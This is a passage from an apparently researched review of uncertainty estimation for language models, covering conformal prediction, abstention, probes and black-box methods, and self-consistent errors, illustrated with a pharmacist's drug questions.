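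The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over questions. If her 99 questions are unusually easy, the threshold will be too low, and coverage will be below 90% for as long as she uses it. With continuous scores, the coverage for a given calibration set follows a beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10. Its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 101), or about 3 percentage points. With 999 labelled questions, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point, but at $20 per lookup the labels cost $19,980 instead of $1,980.

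### Building scores from sampled answers

Many conformal methods for language models compute the score from token probabilities, which users of GPT-6 Astra can't get. In *API Is Enough*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) used sampled answers instead. They calculated that estimating an answer's probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take 9,604 samples per question. But conformal prediction depends only on the order of the scores, so they drew about 20 or 30 samples and used each answer's frequency.

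Frequencies from so few samples produce many ties, which make the sets larger than necessary. Su and colleagues broke the ties with two more terms:

N = −F + λ₁ · H − λ₂ · S

F is the answer's share of the samples. H is the entropy of all the sampled answers, scaled to between 0 and 1, so an answer scores worse if the samples are widely spread. S is the similarity between the answer's embedding and that of the most common answer, which separates answers to the same question that appear equally often. The researchers chose the weights λ₁ and λ₂ on a separate quarter of the labelled questions.

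On trivia questions with Llama 2 13B, this score gave slightly smaller sets than the best of three conformal methods that used token probabilities:

| Error limit | Coverage with sampled answers | Average set size: sampled answers | Average set size: token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.1% | 2.19 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 75.3% | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| 30% | 70.3% | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| 35% | 65.1% | 0.90 | 0.96 |

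An average below one means that some sets were empty. In a separate test with 20 samples and a 20% error limit, adding the extra terms to frequency reduced the average set size from nearly 6.5 answers to 4.27.

The sampled score's advantage over token probabilities was less consistent on WebQuestions, a dataset of questions that people typed into a search engine. At an error limit of 35%, the sampled score needed an average of 5.33 answers per set, while the best token-probability method needed 4.54. At 40%, the sampled score needed fewer answers than that method, 2.68 against 2.86.

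Su and colleagues treated open-weight models from 2023 as black boxes and did not test any commercial ones. They also did not test error limits below 20%, so their results don't show how large the sets would be at the hospital's 10% limit.

### When the correct answer is missing from the samples

Free-text questions, unlike multiple-choice questions, have no complete list of possible answers. If the model never samples the correct answer, no set drawn from its samples can contain it. When this happens on 15% of questions, coverage can't exceed 85%, whatever the score or threshold.

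Su and colleagues give the correct answer an infinite score in such cases. If the correct answer is missing for 15 of the pharmacist's 99 calibration questions, only 84 scores are finite, so the 90th smallest is infinite. The proof still holds, but only for the set of all possible answers, which nobody can write down.

In practice, the correct answer is often missing from a model's samples. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) drew 50 answers to each question from three open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, aiming for 90% coverage on six datasets. Coverage fell short in 16 of the 18 model-dataset pairs. In 15 of those 16, it equalled the share of questions for which the correct answer appeared among the samples, so a better score could not have raised it. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, coverage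 ranged from 20.7% to 36.7%.

A larger model helped only a little. Across all six datasets, the samples included the correct answer for 61.1% of questions with Qwen3-8B and 66.0% with Qwen3-32B. Strong commercial models probably do better, but Azizi did not test any.

A user can find out in advance which error limits are possible. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate the lowest limit by counting the calibration questions with no correct answer among the samples and dividing by n + 1. In the pharmacist's case this gives 15/100, or 15%. But their calibration rule also counts the new question as a possible error, so the lowest limit she could set is 16%.

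They tested this with 20 samples per question on five open-weight models and six datasets. Coverage generally met the target when the error limit was above the estimated minimum, and missed it when the limit was below. Drawing more samples lowered the minimum, but by less each time.

As another solution, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) proposes adding an element to the set to represent every answer the model has not produced. This makes 90% coverage possible again, but when a set includes that element, the user learns only that the answer may be something else. In Azizi's tests of this idea, a trained detector added the element to the sets for 45.9% of questions and brought average coverage to 92.4%. The correct answer was missing in 57% of those cases.

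### Removing claims from a long answer

Someone who wants one reliable biography has little use for a set of alternatives. Mohri and Hashimoto's method, conformal factuality, therefore shortens a single answer until what remains is likely enough to be true.

They connect this to prediction sets by treating a vague statement as a set of more specific ones. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true if he was born in Hodgenville or anywhere else in the state. Removing details from an answer enlarges this set, just as raising the threshold adds answers to an ordinary prediction set.

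A language model first splits the answer into separate claims and gives each one a confidence score. In the best-performing version, the score is how many of five further answers to the same question contain the claim. For each calibration answer, a person marks the claims true or false, and the user finds the lowest cutoff that removes every false claim. If an answer has four claims, which appear in 5, 4, 3 and 1 of the further answers, and only the third is false, the cutoff must be above 3, which also removes the fourth claim even though it is true.

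These cutoffs replace the nonconformity scores. With 99 calibration answers and a 10% error limit, the user applies the 90th smallest cutoff to every new answer, and at least 90% of the shortened answers should contain no false claim.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 biographies, 50 questions from Google searches and 50 mathematics problems, and checked the claims by hand. The share of biographies with no false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, but the method removed roughly half of the claims. On the search questions, correctness rose by about 15 percentage points, with a quarter of the claims removed. The gain was similar in mathematics, where the method removed only about 10% of the claims.

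Calibrating on half of each dataset and testing on the other half gave an average correctness very close to the target. Correctness varied across individual splits with a standard deviation of about 9 points, which is unsurprising with 25 answers in each half.

Some of the shortened answers contain very little information. GPT-4's paragraph on the Romanian activist and historian Zamfir Ralli-Arbore covered his party, his campaigns and his scholarship. The filtered version gave only his birth and death years and described him as a political activist from Bessarabia. Another reply listed four people named John Estes, and filtering left a description of only one, a blues musician.

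An answer with no claims counts as correct, because the proof requires that some cutoff always be safe. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that, for models that answer from retrieved documents, filters can achieve high factuality with empty or noncommittal answers, even when the documents contain the information the user asked for. It recommends also measuring how many answers are non-empty and how many are sufficient to answer the question. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) objects that a partly deleted answer may be of little use for the user's task, and calibrates how the model samples its answers instead of filtering them.

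### Refusing to answer

The hospital's rule applies only to answers the pharmacist relies on, but coverage is measured over every question. Conformal abstention fits the rule better. The system answers only when its confidence is above a cutoff, which the user chooses to keep the error rate among accepted answers below α. The confidence score can come from outputs alone. According to *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), for example, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues used the similarity of repeated answers.

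Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, describes how to choose the cutoff. For each candidate λ, the user counts the calibration answers that it would accept, n_λ, and the share of them that are wrong, R(λ). She then adds a safety margin:

U(λ) = R(λ) + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n_λ))

For any one cutoff, the true error rate exceeds U with probability at most δ. She starts with the strictest cutoff and lowers it step by step until U exceeds α, then keeps the last cutoff that passed. Stopping at the first failure keeps the overall risk of choosing a bad cutoff below δ, even though she tests many cutoffs.

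Suppose α and δ are both 10%. If a cutoff accepts 300 calibration answers and six are wrong, U is 0.02 + 0.071 = 0.091, and the cutoff passes. If it accepts only 100, the margin alone is 0.122, so the cutoff fails even with no errors. Exact binomial bounds need far fewer labels. With these, 22 accepted answers without an error are enough, because if the true error rate were 10%, the chance of 22 correct answers in a row would be 0.9²², or just under 10%.

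In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) uses exact bounds of this kind to set separate limits for wrong answers and for answering questions that have no valid answer, such as those with a false premise. A user may care much more about one failure than the other, and a single cutoff on a single score can't control them separately.

However good the score, meeting a strict limit with a weak model means refusing many questions. If a model gets 25 of 100 questions wrong and the limit is 10%, even a perfect score that refused only wrong answers would have to refuse about 17 of them. This would leave 75 correct answers and eight wrong ones. In general, if μ is the model's error rate and is above α, the share of questions it must refuse is at least

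(μ − α) / (1 − α)

Kotte computed this minimum for a 10% limit, using error rates averaged over five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The models got 44% of TriviaQA questions wrong, so they would have to refuse at least 38%. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, they got 80% wrong and would have to refuse at least 78%. With real scores, models have to refuse more than this minimum. For error limits of 20% or lower, Kotte could certify a cutoff in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit, even with the best of three bounds. A model whose error rate is below the limit doesn't have to refuse any questions, so abstention is much more practical with strong models or easy questions.

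### Averages and subgroups

A guarantee about an average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose nine-tenths of the pharmacist's questions are about common drugs and the rest are about rare ones. Coverage of 97% on common drugs and 27% on rare drugs averages out to 90%, which meets the target but gives patients on rare drugs little protection.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to any single answer. A procedure that returned every possible answer to a random 90% of questions, and an empty set for the rest, would have 90% coverage, but the empty sets would never contain the correct answer. The pharmacist therefore can't conclude that sotorasib's target has a 90% chance of being one of the two proteins in her set. Similarly, if 5% of her accepted answers are wrong overall, some of them may still have a 30% chance of being wrong, and given how she weighs errors against the effort of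 checking, she would do better to check those.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) explains that exact coverage for every individual document is infeasible without assumptions about the data, so it aims for coverage within groups, such as topics or types of user. The simplest way to achieve this is to calibrate each group separately. With ten classes of drug and 99 questions for each, the pharmacist would need 990 labels, which would cost $19,800.

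Each abstention cutoff has a probability δ of failing. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that separate cutoffs for each group therefore don't guarantee that all of them hold at once. With ten independent groups and a δ of 10% for each, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A standard correction divides δ among the groups, and the paper adapts it to groups within larger groups. At 1% per group, the minimum number of error-free answers each group needs under the exact bound rises from 22 to 44.

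Groups can share calibration labels if the threshold varies with the question. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) makes the threshold depend on features of the prompt and reports better reliability within subgroups, often with smaller sets for the same coverage. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) compares an adaptive method with ordinary conformal factuality, calibrating both on a mix of questions about inventions and landmarks. Both methods met the target on average, but only the adaptive one came close to it on each topic.

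Azizi instead grouped questions by whether a classifier predicted, from the question alone, that the correct answer would appear among the samples. Average coverage was 74% for questions where the classifier predicted that it would, compared with 65% overall. This grouping helps users decide which questions to send to the model, although 74% is still well below the 90% target.

### What the size of a set reveals

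Critics can fairly object that a guarantee is of little use if the sets can be any size. Defenders reply that the size of the sets shows how weak the model or the score is. A constant confidence score can have an ECE of 0 and still be useless, as in the pharmacist's ten-question example. In conformal prediction, the same score would put every candidate in every set, and the user would notice at once.

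Tests by Li and colleagues support this reply. When they changed the parts of their confidence score, coverage stayed about the same but set size changed noticeably. Users can therefore compare scores, or models, by how large their sets are at the same coverage.

However, set size is a reliable warning only if the sets can grow. With Qwen3-8B, Azizi's sets contained an average of 1.82 answers on TriviaQA and 1.77 on SimpleQA, but they included the correct answer for 81.1% of the TriviaQA questions and only 36.7% of the SimpleQA questions. The model gave few distinct answers to the SimpleQA questions, so the sets stayed small even when they contained every answer it had produced. Before relying on small sets, a user should check how often the model's samples include the correct answer to her calibration questions.

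Abstention makes the guarantee's drawback easier to see because the pharmacist must look up every refused question herself. If meeting the hospital's limit meant refusing 78% of her questions, she would know that the model could save her at most 22% of the lookups.

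## The view that outputs alone are not enough

The better the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, the fewer questions the pharmacist has to look up herself. If she still has to look up most of them to meet her hospital's limit, she needs a better score. Supporters of a fifth view argue that she can't get one from text, and that trustworthy estimates require log-probabilities, hidden states or some richer interface.

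Suppose a model answers two questions with one fluent sentence each. It gave the key word a probability of 0.95 in one sentence and 0.40 in the other, where several alternatives were almost as likely. The interface returns only the sentences, so the reader can't see the difference. Asking each question many times might reveal it, but each repetition requires another request.

In Cacioli's experiment with Gemma 3 4B, the model's hidden states separated right answers from wrong ones far better than its stated confidence did. This suggests that relying on outputs alone can lose a lot of information.

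### The observability theorem

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) argues, with a supporting proof, that larger models and more training can't close this gap, because the problem is in the interface.

Let π(r | q) be the probability that a model gives response r to question q, where one possible response is to abstain. This probability depends only on the question, since the model can't observe the state of the world when it answers. The model is "epistemically honest" in a given world, with margin ε, if, with probability at least 1 − ε, it answers correctly when the question has a verifiable answer in that world and abstains when it has none.

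Their example is a question about what a Dr. Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study of mitochondrial decay. In world A the study exists, and an honest model reports its conclusion. In world B there is no such researcher, and an honest model abstains. The question is the same in both worlds, so the model's probabilities are the same too. Honesty in both worlds would require

π(correct answer | q) + π(abstain | q) ≥ 2(1 − ε)

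With a margin of 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.8. The probabilities of two different responses can't add up to more than 1, so no model can be honest in both worlds with any margin below 0.5.

Mason and Anand use another theorem, about learning, to argue that a search tool may not solve the problem, even though a search would return different documents in the two worlds. They assume that a supervisor rewards the model's answers but has limited resources for checking each one. If the supervisor can't find out whether the study exists within those limits, they see the same question and the same plausible answer in both worlds and give the same reward. The model therefore can't learn from the reward to answer in one world and abstain in the other. Adding more judges doesn't help if each judge sees only what the previous one passed on.

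A computer checked the proofs, but as Mason and Anand acknowledge, this confirms only that the conclusions follow from the definitions. It doesn't show whether the definitions describe real systems.

### What the theorem leaves possible

This kind of honesty is much stricter than calibration. Suppose users ask about 100 obscure studies, of which 70 exist. A model that answers every question, gets those 70 right and states a confidence of 0.7 each time is perfectly calibrated. It isn't honest by Mason and Anand's definition, because it should have abstained on the other 30. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out calibration on average.

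The proof doesn't rule out useful ranking either. It compares one question across two possible worlds, while AUROC compares different questions in the user's actual world. Those questions differ in wording and obscurity, and their answers differ in length and style. An external calibrator can learn from labelled answers which of these features correlate with mistakes. Mason and Anand also limit their result to checking under time and cost constraints while a system is in use. They exclude data that people have labelled beforehand without such constraints, such as the 100 answers that the pharmacist looks up to fit a calibrator.

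The calibrator still couldn't distinguish world A from world B if the question and answer were identical in both. A search of a reliable database could, and Mason and Anand agree that such outside evidence is the way around their honesty theorem.

The proof applies to internal signals as much as to outputs. If the model had the same training in both worlds, it has the same weights, so the same question produces the same hidden states and token probabilities. If the existence of the study changed the training data, the hidden states may differ, but so may the answers, and then the proof no longer applies. The case for internal signals therefore has to rest on measurements of how well they work.

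The learning theorem also has a gap, because it covers only the reward for an answer that the supervisor lacks the resources to check. A model could learn from questions that are easier to check to abstain whenever the retrieved documents don't mention the study, and then apply the same rule in the case of Dr. Yamamoto.

### The proposed interface

Mason and Anand propose that vendors return more than text. Their "tensor interface" adds the entropy of the probabilities at each token, the log-probabilities, summaries of the model's attention (how it weighs earlier tokens) and pointers to any sources it retrieved. They argue that training can easily teach a model to sound confident, but that ordinary training can't change these numbers without also changing what the model predicts. They leave open whether someone could train a model to fake them. Returning the entropy adds about 2.4% to the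 cost of running the model.

The entropy test used four open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half of the 200 questions had known answers. The other half asked about things like nonexistent people and future events, where the right response was to abstain. A judge chose which responses to check, and the system replaced any fabrication it found with an abstention. Without checks, 75.8% of responses were right. The table shows how that percentage rose with the share of responses checked.

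| How the judge chose responses | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| Token entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| Token entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

If every check corrected any error in the response, checking a random 10% of responses would give about 78.2%, and checking 30% about 83.1%. Response length therefore did little better than chance with the smallest budget, while entropy was clearly useful. The citation lookup was necessary because the models wrote invented citations with lower entropy than real ones, which misled the judge.

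However, the advantage of 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points is over response length, which is a weak baseline. None of the judges used agreement among repeated answers, which Mason and Anand themselves call the most sophisticated text-based method.

In Mason and Anand's experiments, the models' stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, so they usually stated more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. But reversing the ranking turns an AUROC of 0.28 into 0.72, close to the 0.757 that entropy achieved. The text therefore did contain a signal, and a user with some labelled answers could have discovered that the ranking needed to be reversed. The models' higher confidence in fabrications probably depends on the questions, many of which Mason and Anand designed to provoke fabrication. On the exam questions that Tao and colleagues used, stronger models usually stated more confidence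 in right answers than in wrong ones.

### Comparisons on the same model

To measure what internal signals add, researchers need to test them against good black-box methods on the same model and questions. Ou and colleagues did this for log-probabilities, using small models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families that answered without writing out their reasoning. They ranked 16 methods by average performance on seven metrics. The top two were the degree measure and EigV, both black-box, graph-based measures of agreement. The probability of the whole answer, which requires log-probabilities, came third.

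Their AUROCs for Qwen3-1.7B show how close the two kinds of method can be. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

| Method | Access needed | TriviaQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSDetector (agreement and self-assessment) | Text | 0.723 | 0.627 |
| Degree measure | Text | 0.699 | 0.546 |
| Perplexity (average log-probability per token) | Log-probabilities | 0.710 | 0.638 |
| Probability of the whole answer | Log-probabilities | 0.676 | 0.561 |

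The HumanEval figures are uncertain by about ±0.04, so the best text method and the best log-probability method in the table are effectively tied on both datasets. But the text methods need several requests per question, and log-probabilities come with a single answer, so a vendor that returned log-probabilities would save its users money even if their uncertainty estimates got no better.

Log-probabilities may be more useful when combined with repeated answers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) adds token-level evidence to the samples already drawn for semantic entropy, to help when the model repeatedly gives answers with the same wrong meaning. Errors the model makes confidently every time remained hard to identify.

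Hidden states are a richer source of information than log-probabilities, and the evidence for using them is stronger. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the hidden states whether an answer is right. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) cites such work by Azaria and Mitchell (2023). Klassert's master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), applied probes to computer programs, using test suites to determine which were correct.

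One of his experiments compared a probe with published methods for recalibrating output probabilities. All of them used programs that Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, had written for LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic problems, and he evaluated the probe on the same test split. The measure was the Brier skill score:

BSS = 1 − Brier / Brier_ref

Brier_ref is the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy, so that constant confidence scores 0 and perfect confidence scores 1. The probe, which used only the hidden state at the last token, scored 0.589. The best recalibration method scored 0.468, and Platt scaling scored 0.377. The probe's Brier score was therefore about 23% lower than the best recalibration method's.

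This is a substantial advantage over log-probabilities, but Klassert left out black-box methods, so the study doesn't show an advantage over methods that use only text. A calibrator that takes the question and answer as input, as Pinocchio does, might have learned some of the same things from the same labels.

Klassert's other results give some reason to think that much of the signal probes find concerns how hard the problem is, which a calibrator could partly judge from the problem's text. On LiveCodeBench, probes on the last token of the program had AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.90 for four models. Probes on the first token of the response, when the model has processed little more than the question, already had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.86.

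Hidden states can also help locate a mistake within a program, which a single confidence score for the whole program can't do. In programs already known to be wrong, Klassert used a probe to rank the lines by risk. For Qwen3-Coder, the top three lines included a faulty one 81% of the time, compared with 59% for a random ranking. The labels for faulty lines came from automated repairs, which may have changed more than the original mistake.

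### Whether the advantage survives on new data

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn features specific to those examples. *GRADE* (2026) uses gradients as well as hidden states to reduce reliance on such features. The main aim of *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* is also to improve how probes generalise.

Klassert tested this by training probes on LiveCodeBench and evaluating them on BigCodeBench, whose tasks depend heavily on software libraries, and vice versa. The largest drop was for GPT-OSS-20B, where a probe trained on LiveCodeBench had an AUROC of 0.861 on new problems from that benchmark, but one trained on BigCodeBench reached only 0.734 on them. In most other pairings AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.12, and in one it rose slightly. Holding out one programming domain within BigCodeBench, such as cryptography, lowered AUROC by about 0.02 or less on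 average.

Klassert reports the best of six versions of the probe for each pairing, so a user who had to choose a version in advance would probably do slightly worse. The probes were also much weaker on BigCodeBench, where their best AUROCs were between 0.64 and 0.73 even when he trained them on its standard short instructions.

A drop of 0.12 could erase a probe's advantage over a black-box method. Measuring agreement among repeated answers requires no training, so it doesn't depend on transfer from training data, though its performance also varies by task. Klassert's results show that probes remain somewhat useful on new data, but not that they still outperform black-box methods, because the test didn't include one.

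Some methods also bring out part of the hidden information without giving users access to the model's internals. Cacioli's fine-tuning made Gemma's stated confidence a much better guide to whether its trivia answers were correct, and a vendor could try the same with its own models. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains a separate proxy model on 1,000 answers from the target model, ten for each of 100 prompts. It reports performance competitive with methods that use internal signals.

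### The argument from audits

People who audit AI systems for the public have had a similar dispute. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need access to the model's internals and information about how the developer built it. Their main concern is dangerous behaviour, but part of their argument also applies to uncertainty. They point out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. An auditor can find an input that causes a failure, but can't prove by querying alone that no such input exists.

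Conformal prediction fits this principle, since its guarantee depends on exchangeability and holds only on average. That may be enough for the pharmacist, whose questions next month will probably resemble this month's, but not for an auditor checking whether some unusual drug name makes the model give a dangerous answer with high confidence. A random sample may never include that name.

Casper and colleagues also warn that black-box access keeps auditors from studying input and output filters separately from the model. A user who gets five identical refusals can't tell whether they came from a consistently unsure model or from a filter. They add that the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how the models made them, so an explanation attached to a confidence score is weak evidence that the score is sound.

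*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that black-box results reflect how a system behaves in practice. This is an advantage for measuring confidence, because the pharmacist's labelled answers show the error rate of the whole product, including its filters and search tools, whereas a probe measures only what happens inside the model.

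### What vendors could return instead

Vendors have reasons to withhold internals. Casper and colleagues describe the concern that wider access could leak a developer's models or trade secrets, and that other people could then misuse a leaked model. The risk depends on what the vendor shares. A small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose a significant risk, but certain products of weights and activations might allow someone to reconstruct the parameters. Log-probabilities are less revealing, but they still help a competitor train an imitation, since a list of probabilities contains more information than one chosen word.

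These reasons are much weaker against returning a single number. Mason and Anand describe an intermediate option in which the vendor computes a warning from internal signals and returns only the warning. A vendor could, for example, run a probe on its own servers and attach a confidence score to each answer. Mason and Anand object that outsiders couldn't verify such a score. Outsiders couldn't check how the vendor computed it, but they could check whether it works by comparing it with labelled answers, as they would any other score. Google's claim that Gemini Decision 1 makes "calibrated" decisions could be tested the same way. Users would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the score, and the vendor might not announce the change.

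Casper and colleagues propose interfaces that let auditors run their own analyses on a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In one version, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and the developer then runs them on the real one. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open problem, but a test of confidence scores would need fairly little access to the internals, since Klassert's best-calibrated probe used one hidden state per answer.

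Such a test on a frontier model would settle most of the dispute. The vendor would release log-probabilities and hidden states for a shared set of answers, or let auditors analyse them on its premises. Researchers would compare a probe with a text-based calibrator trained on the same labels, and with the agreement and stated confidence of repeated answers. They would report AUROC and Brier scores, first on subjects used to train the probe and calibrator and then on a new one. If the probe kept a clear lead on the new subject, users would have good reason to demand at least a score computed by the vendor. If the lead disappeared there, the pharmacist would do better to spend her money on a second sample and some labelled answers.

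## Can outputs reveal errors that a model repeats?

Sampling again doesn't help the pharmacist if the model repeats its mistake. Suppose she asks five times which protein sotorasib targets, and each time the model answers KRAS G12D with a stated confidence of 95%. The right answer is KRAS G12C. Self-consistency is 1 and semantic entropy is 0, the best possible values, and the average of self-consistency and stated confidence is 0.975. With a threshold of 0.8, she would accept the wrong answer without checking it.

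Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call errors that a model repeats self-consistent errors. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original. They compared nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but at least as many self-consistent ones, so a larger share of their errors was self-consistent. The low temperature probably inflates the count of self-consistent errors, since it makes answers agree more.

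*From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports on diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it token by token. Wrong answers that stayed stable within and across 20 runs made up 13.4% of all errors. In nearly all of these cases, all 20 runs gave the same answer.

Recent frontier models can also make systematic errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six of them could match three pieces of writing to their authors' ages. Three models did about as well as random matching or worse, while stating an average confidence of 73% to 88%. One of these three got every match wrong in 24 of 42 sessions, compared with the 14 expected from random matching. The study used only three pieces of writing, so it can't establish how common such errors are.

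### What repeated answers measure

As the number of samples grows, self-consistency approaches the probability that the model gives its most common answer. Ten thousand samples would measure this probability very precisely, but not the probability that the answer is right. The two are close only if the model's training happened to make them so.

*Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) estimated how well sampled answers can predict a model's errors. The researchers drew ten answers to each question and used an entailment model to compare every pair. They trained a neural network on labelled examples to predict errors from the full table of comparisons. On two question-answering datasets and three open-weight models, the best existing measures of agreement did almost as well as this network. Better formulas for scoring the same samples are therefore unlikely to help much.

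Agreement between a model's answers is most useful as a sign of correctness when a model that doesn't know the answer guesses differently each time. This may be why semantic entropy did well on the short factual questions in Wang and Zhang's benchmark but was near chance on the harder questions Hayes and colleagues used to test Pinocchio. On those harder questions, a model may repeat the same faulty reasoning.

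Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that most uncertainty methods for language models are forms of clustering, which can measure how tightly answers group together but not whether the group is right. They also count P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, as clustering, because answers with high and low scores form separate clusters in the model's hidden states. But the model computes P(True) from those states, so some separation is likely whether or not higher-scoring answers are more often correct.

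Their own data also suggest that the methods don't all measure the same thing. On a set of science questions, they compared the 10% of answers that each of three methods rated most uncertain. For each pair of methods, the number of answers on both lists divided by the number on at least one was between 0.08 and 0.22, compared with about 0.05 for two random lists. Combining the methods might therefore catch more errors than using any one alone.

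Tan and colleagues tested the methods directly on self-consistent errors. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on others. They selected the self-consistent errors for having no variation, which largely explains this gap. The results for P(True) are more informative. Its AUROC averaged about 0.66 on self-consistent errors over four models and two datasets, compared with 0.79 on other errors. A model's judgement of its own answer can therefore give a weak warning even when its samples all agree.

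### When varied answers are all acceptable

Variation can also mislead users in the opposite direction, by making correct answers look uncertain. If the pharmacist asks for the usual dose of aspirin, three replies might give a dose for pain relief and two the much smaller daily dose for preventing blood clots. Each is right for its purpose, but self-consistency is 0.6 and semantic entropy is 0.67 nats. The scores would be the same if the model had split three to two between a right answer and a wrong one.

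*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested uncertainty methods on ambiguous questions using Gemma 3 12B. When a question had several correct answers, correct responses received higher uncertainty scores that overlapped more with those of wrong answers, so a right answer can look doubtful. Unclear questions received lower scores than wrong answers because the model could choose one interpretation and answer confidently, so the ambiguity can go unnoticed.

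Ambiguous questions also affect the evidence for agreement-based methods. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA are ambiguous, and that the work introducing another dataset, AmbigQA, found ambiguity in more than half of natural queries. Some apparent mistakes in these tests may be reasonable answers to another reading of the question.

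### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

One way to separate the two is to clarify the question first. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, describe a method by Hou and colleagues that generates several clarified versions of a question and answers each one. If x is the question, Y the answer and c a clarification, the uncertainty due to ambiguity is

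A = H(Y | x) − E_c[H(Y | x, c)]

The first term is the entropy of all the answers together, and the second is the average entropy once the question is clear. If every reply about aspirin agrees once the question states the purpose, A = 0.67 − 0 = 0.67, so all the uncertainty came from the wording. If three of five replies name one target for sotorasib and the other two each name a different one, the entropy is 0.95. Clarifying the question would probably not change the replies, so A would be 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. The pharmacist should specify the purpose when asking about aspirin, but look up the target of sotorasib.

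Hou and colleagues call A aleatoric uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, whereas a user can remove A by answering a question. They propose calling uncertainty epistemic whenever some available experiment would reduce it. The distinction then depends on what the system can ask or look up, which makes it more useful to someone deciding what to do next.

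*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) presents a method that labels the source of uncertainty as ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. The researchers checked the labels by clarifying the questions. Uncertainty fell least for questions labelled as knowledge gaps and most for those labelled ambiguous, where it fell by 37% in one test of Llama 3 8B and by 67% in another. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes detecting ambiguity from a question's possible interpretations instead of the model's answers, which could help when a model always interprets a question the same way.

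Another approach is to ask for pairs of answers. If a model's suggestions for a story character's name vary because many names would suit, seeing "Anna" as the first answer should have little effect on its second. But if it is unsure when a battle took place, seeing "1643" first may make it repeat that date. Johnson and colleagues (2024) train models to predict pairs of answers and use this dependence between them to measure missing knowledge. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) write in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* that Johnson and colleagues evaluated their method only on synthetic data, and that a related method by Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues had limited benefits on ordinary questions with one right answer.

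*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to single tokens. Only one country fits "Vänern is the largest lake in", but many continuations fit "Vänern is". The method inserts a possible continuation into the prompt and measures how much the model's uncertainty falls. It predicted better than chance whether a much larger model would be confident about the next token. The method needs token probabilities, but a user without them could try a rough version by pasting an earlier answer into the prompt and asking again.

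None of these methods solves the pharmacist's original problem. If the model always gives the same answer, H(Y | x) is 0, which leaves no uncertainty to divide between ambiguity and ignorance. Showing the model its own answer again won't change anything either. *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (2024) argues for checking answers across different versions of a question, which can expose errors that depend on the wording. This is less likely to expose a false belief that the model holds however she phrases the question.

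### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

Training might reveal these errors if prompting doesn't. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The five datasets covered general academic questions and arithmetic problems, each in four-option and ten-option versions, and four-option medical questions. The researchers held out whole topics for testing and had the models answer without written reasoning.

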